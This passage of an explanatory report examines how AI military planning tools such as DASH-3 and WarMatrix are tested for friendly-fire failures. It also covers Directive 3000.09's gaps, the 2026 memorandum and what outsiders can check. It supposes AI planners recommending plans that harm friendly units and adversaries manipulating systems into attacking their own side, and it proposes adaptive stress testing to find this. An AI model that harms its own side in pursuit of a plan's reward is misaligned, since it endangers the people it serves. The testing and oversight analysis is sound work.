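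DASH-3's simulation also had a limit. The simulator couldn't fully include the weather, so staff introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. This works for a few exercises, but a stress-testing program could not have searched through thousands of storms to find the one that leads to a plan routing a convoy through a relay station. Ohlund's team also saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. That is reassuring about the facts in the plans, but it doesn't show whether friendly equipment was given enough weight.

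### WarMatrix

The Air Force is also building a system that could run far more simulations. Military Times' *US Air Force wants AI to power high-speed wargaming* (2025) describes its request for WarMatrix, a cloud-based "digital sandbox" that would run wargames up to 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a ten-hour mission takes 3.6 seconds. One copy of the system could finish 3,000 missions in three hours, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure. It would need about 125 days for the same chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

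According to a U.S. Air Force release, WarMatrix had its first operational use in a two-week wargame in Alexandria, Virginia, with more than 150 participants. It combines existing models instead of replacing them. *WarMatrix*, a set of Air Force briefing slides, describes a system in which AFSIM, the Air Force's combat simulation software, works out the result of every engagement. The system logs events so that analysts can trace them, and it checks whether plans are physically feasible. The designers intend it to generate plans with AI, and the slides list reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as one method.

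An event log could supply the separate record of losses. But the slides don't mention friendly fire or friendly losses, describe the rewards, or specify whether one friendly unit can damage another in the simulation. The roadmap, which runs to fiscal year 2032, lists logistics and land forces among the main development work, so early versions may not model depots or relay stations in enough detail for a planner to harm them.

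The Air Force credits WarMatrix with cutting the time to develop wargames and operational plans by 70% to 80%. Feasibility checks would pass plan B, because it is entirely feasible. If the system's plans then go to commanders with physics-based approval, the column for stations matters more than it did when staff drew up each plan by hand.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on testing autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and "realistic" testing during development and under operational conditions. The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend, and stop or request operator input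 if it can't.

The officials responsible for test standards must pay particular attention to unintended engagements, which include a weapon firing on its own side's patrol. They must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. If a planner's software has changed since it completed 300 clean runs, those runs are weak evidence of how it will behave now.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption appears to cover batteries like the Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, although the testing requirements still apply to them.

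The directive's scope leaves a larger gap, because it excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons. The relay station planner could be sending out unarmed lorries, and the DASH-3 tools recommended plans to people, so neither seems to fall under it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action. The directive probably doesn't require tests of such tools, though other Pentagon rules may.

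The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No new text seems to be public, though the department could have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum calls for both removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and rigorous testing, so much will depend on how the Pentagon balances the two.

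A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire. His question covered both weapons and targeting recommendations from decision-support software. He also asked about enemies who might manipulate a system to make it attack its own side. A tester could look for that weakness with adaptive stress testing, by having the search program control the enemy and rewarding it for friendly losses.

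### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare the 2023 directive with the published descriptions of a system, but it is harder to see how the Pentagon applied it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when reporters asked about particular weapons, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on their reviews. The Pentagon has also not published its newest targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a version approved in April 2026 that would have AI initiate actions while people monitor it.

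Congress can learn more than the public. A legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, would require the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees about any waiver of the directive within 30 days, including the reasons and expected duration. The notice could include a classified annex.

More information about test methods may become public. The June memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, with publication "where appropriate". Even if the methods are published, an outsider would also need a particular system's test results to judge that system.

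The WarMatrix slides list academia among the groups with rights to the software, so university researchers may eventually be able to run the relay station test themselves. Checking DASH-3 would only require the Air Force to publish the number of plans, its definition of "viable" and the friendly losses each tool's plans incurred. The Air Force held the trial at an unclassified site, which removes one possible reason for withholding that information.
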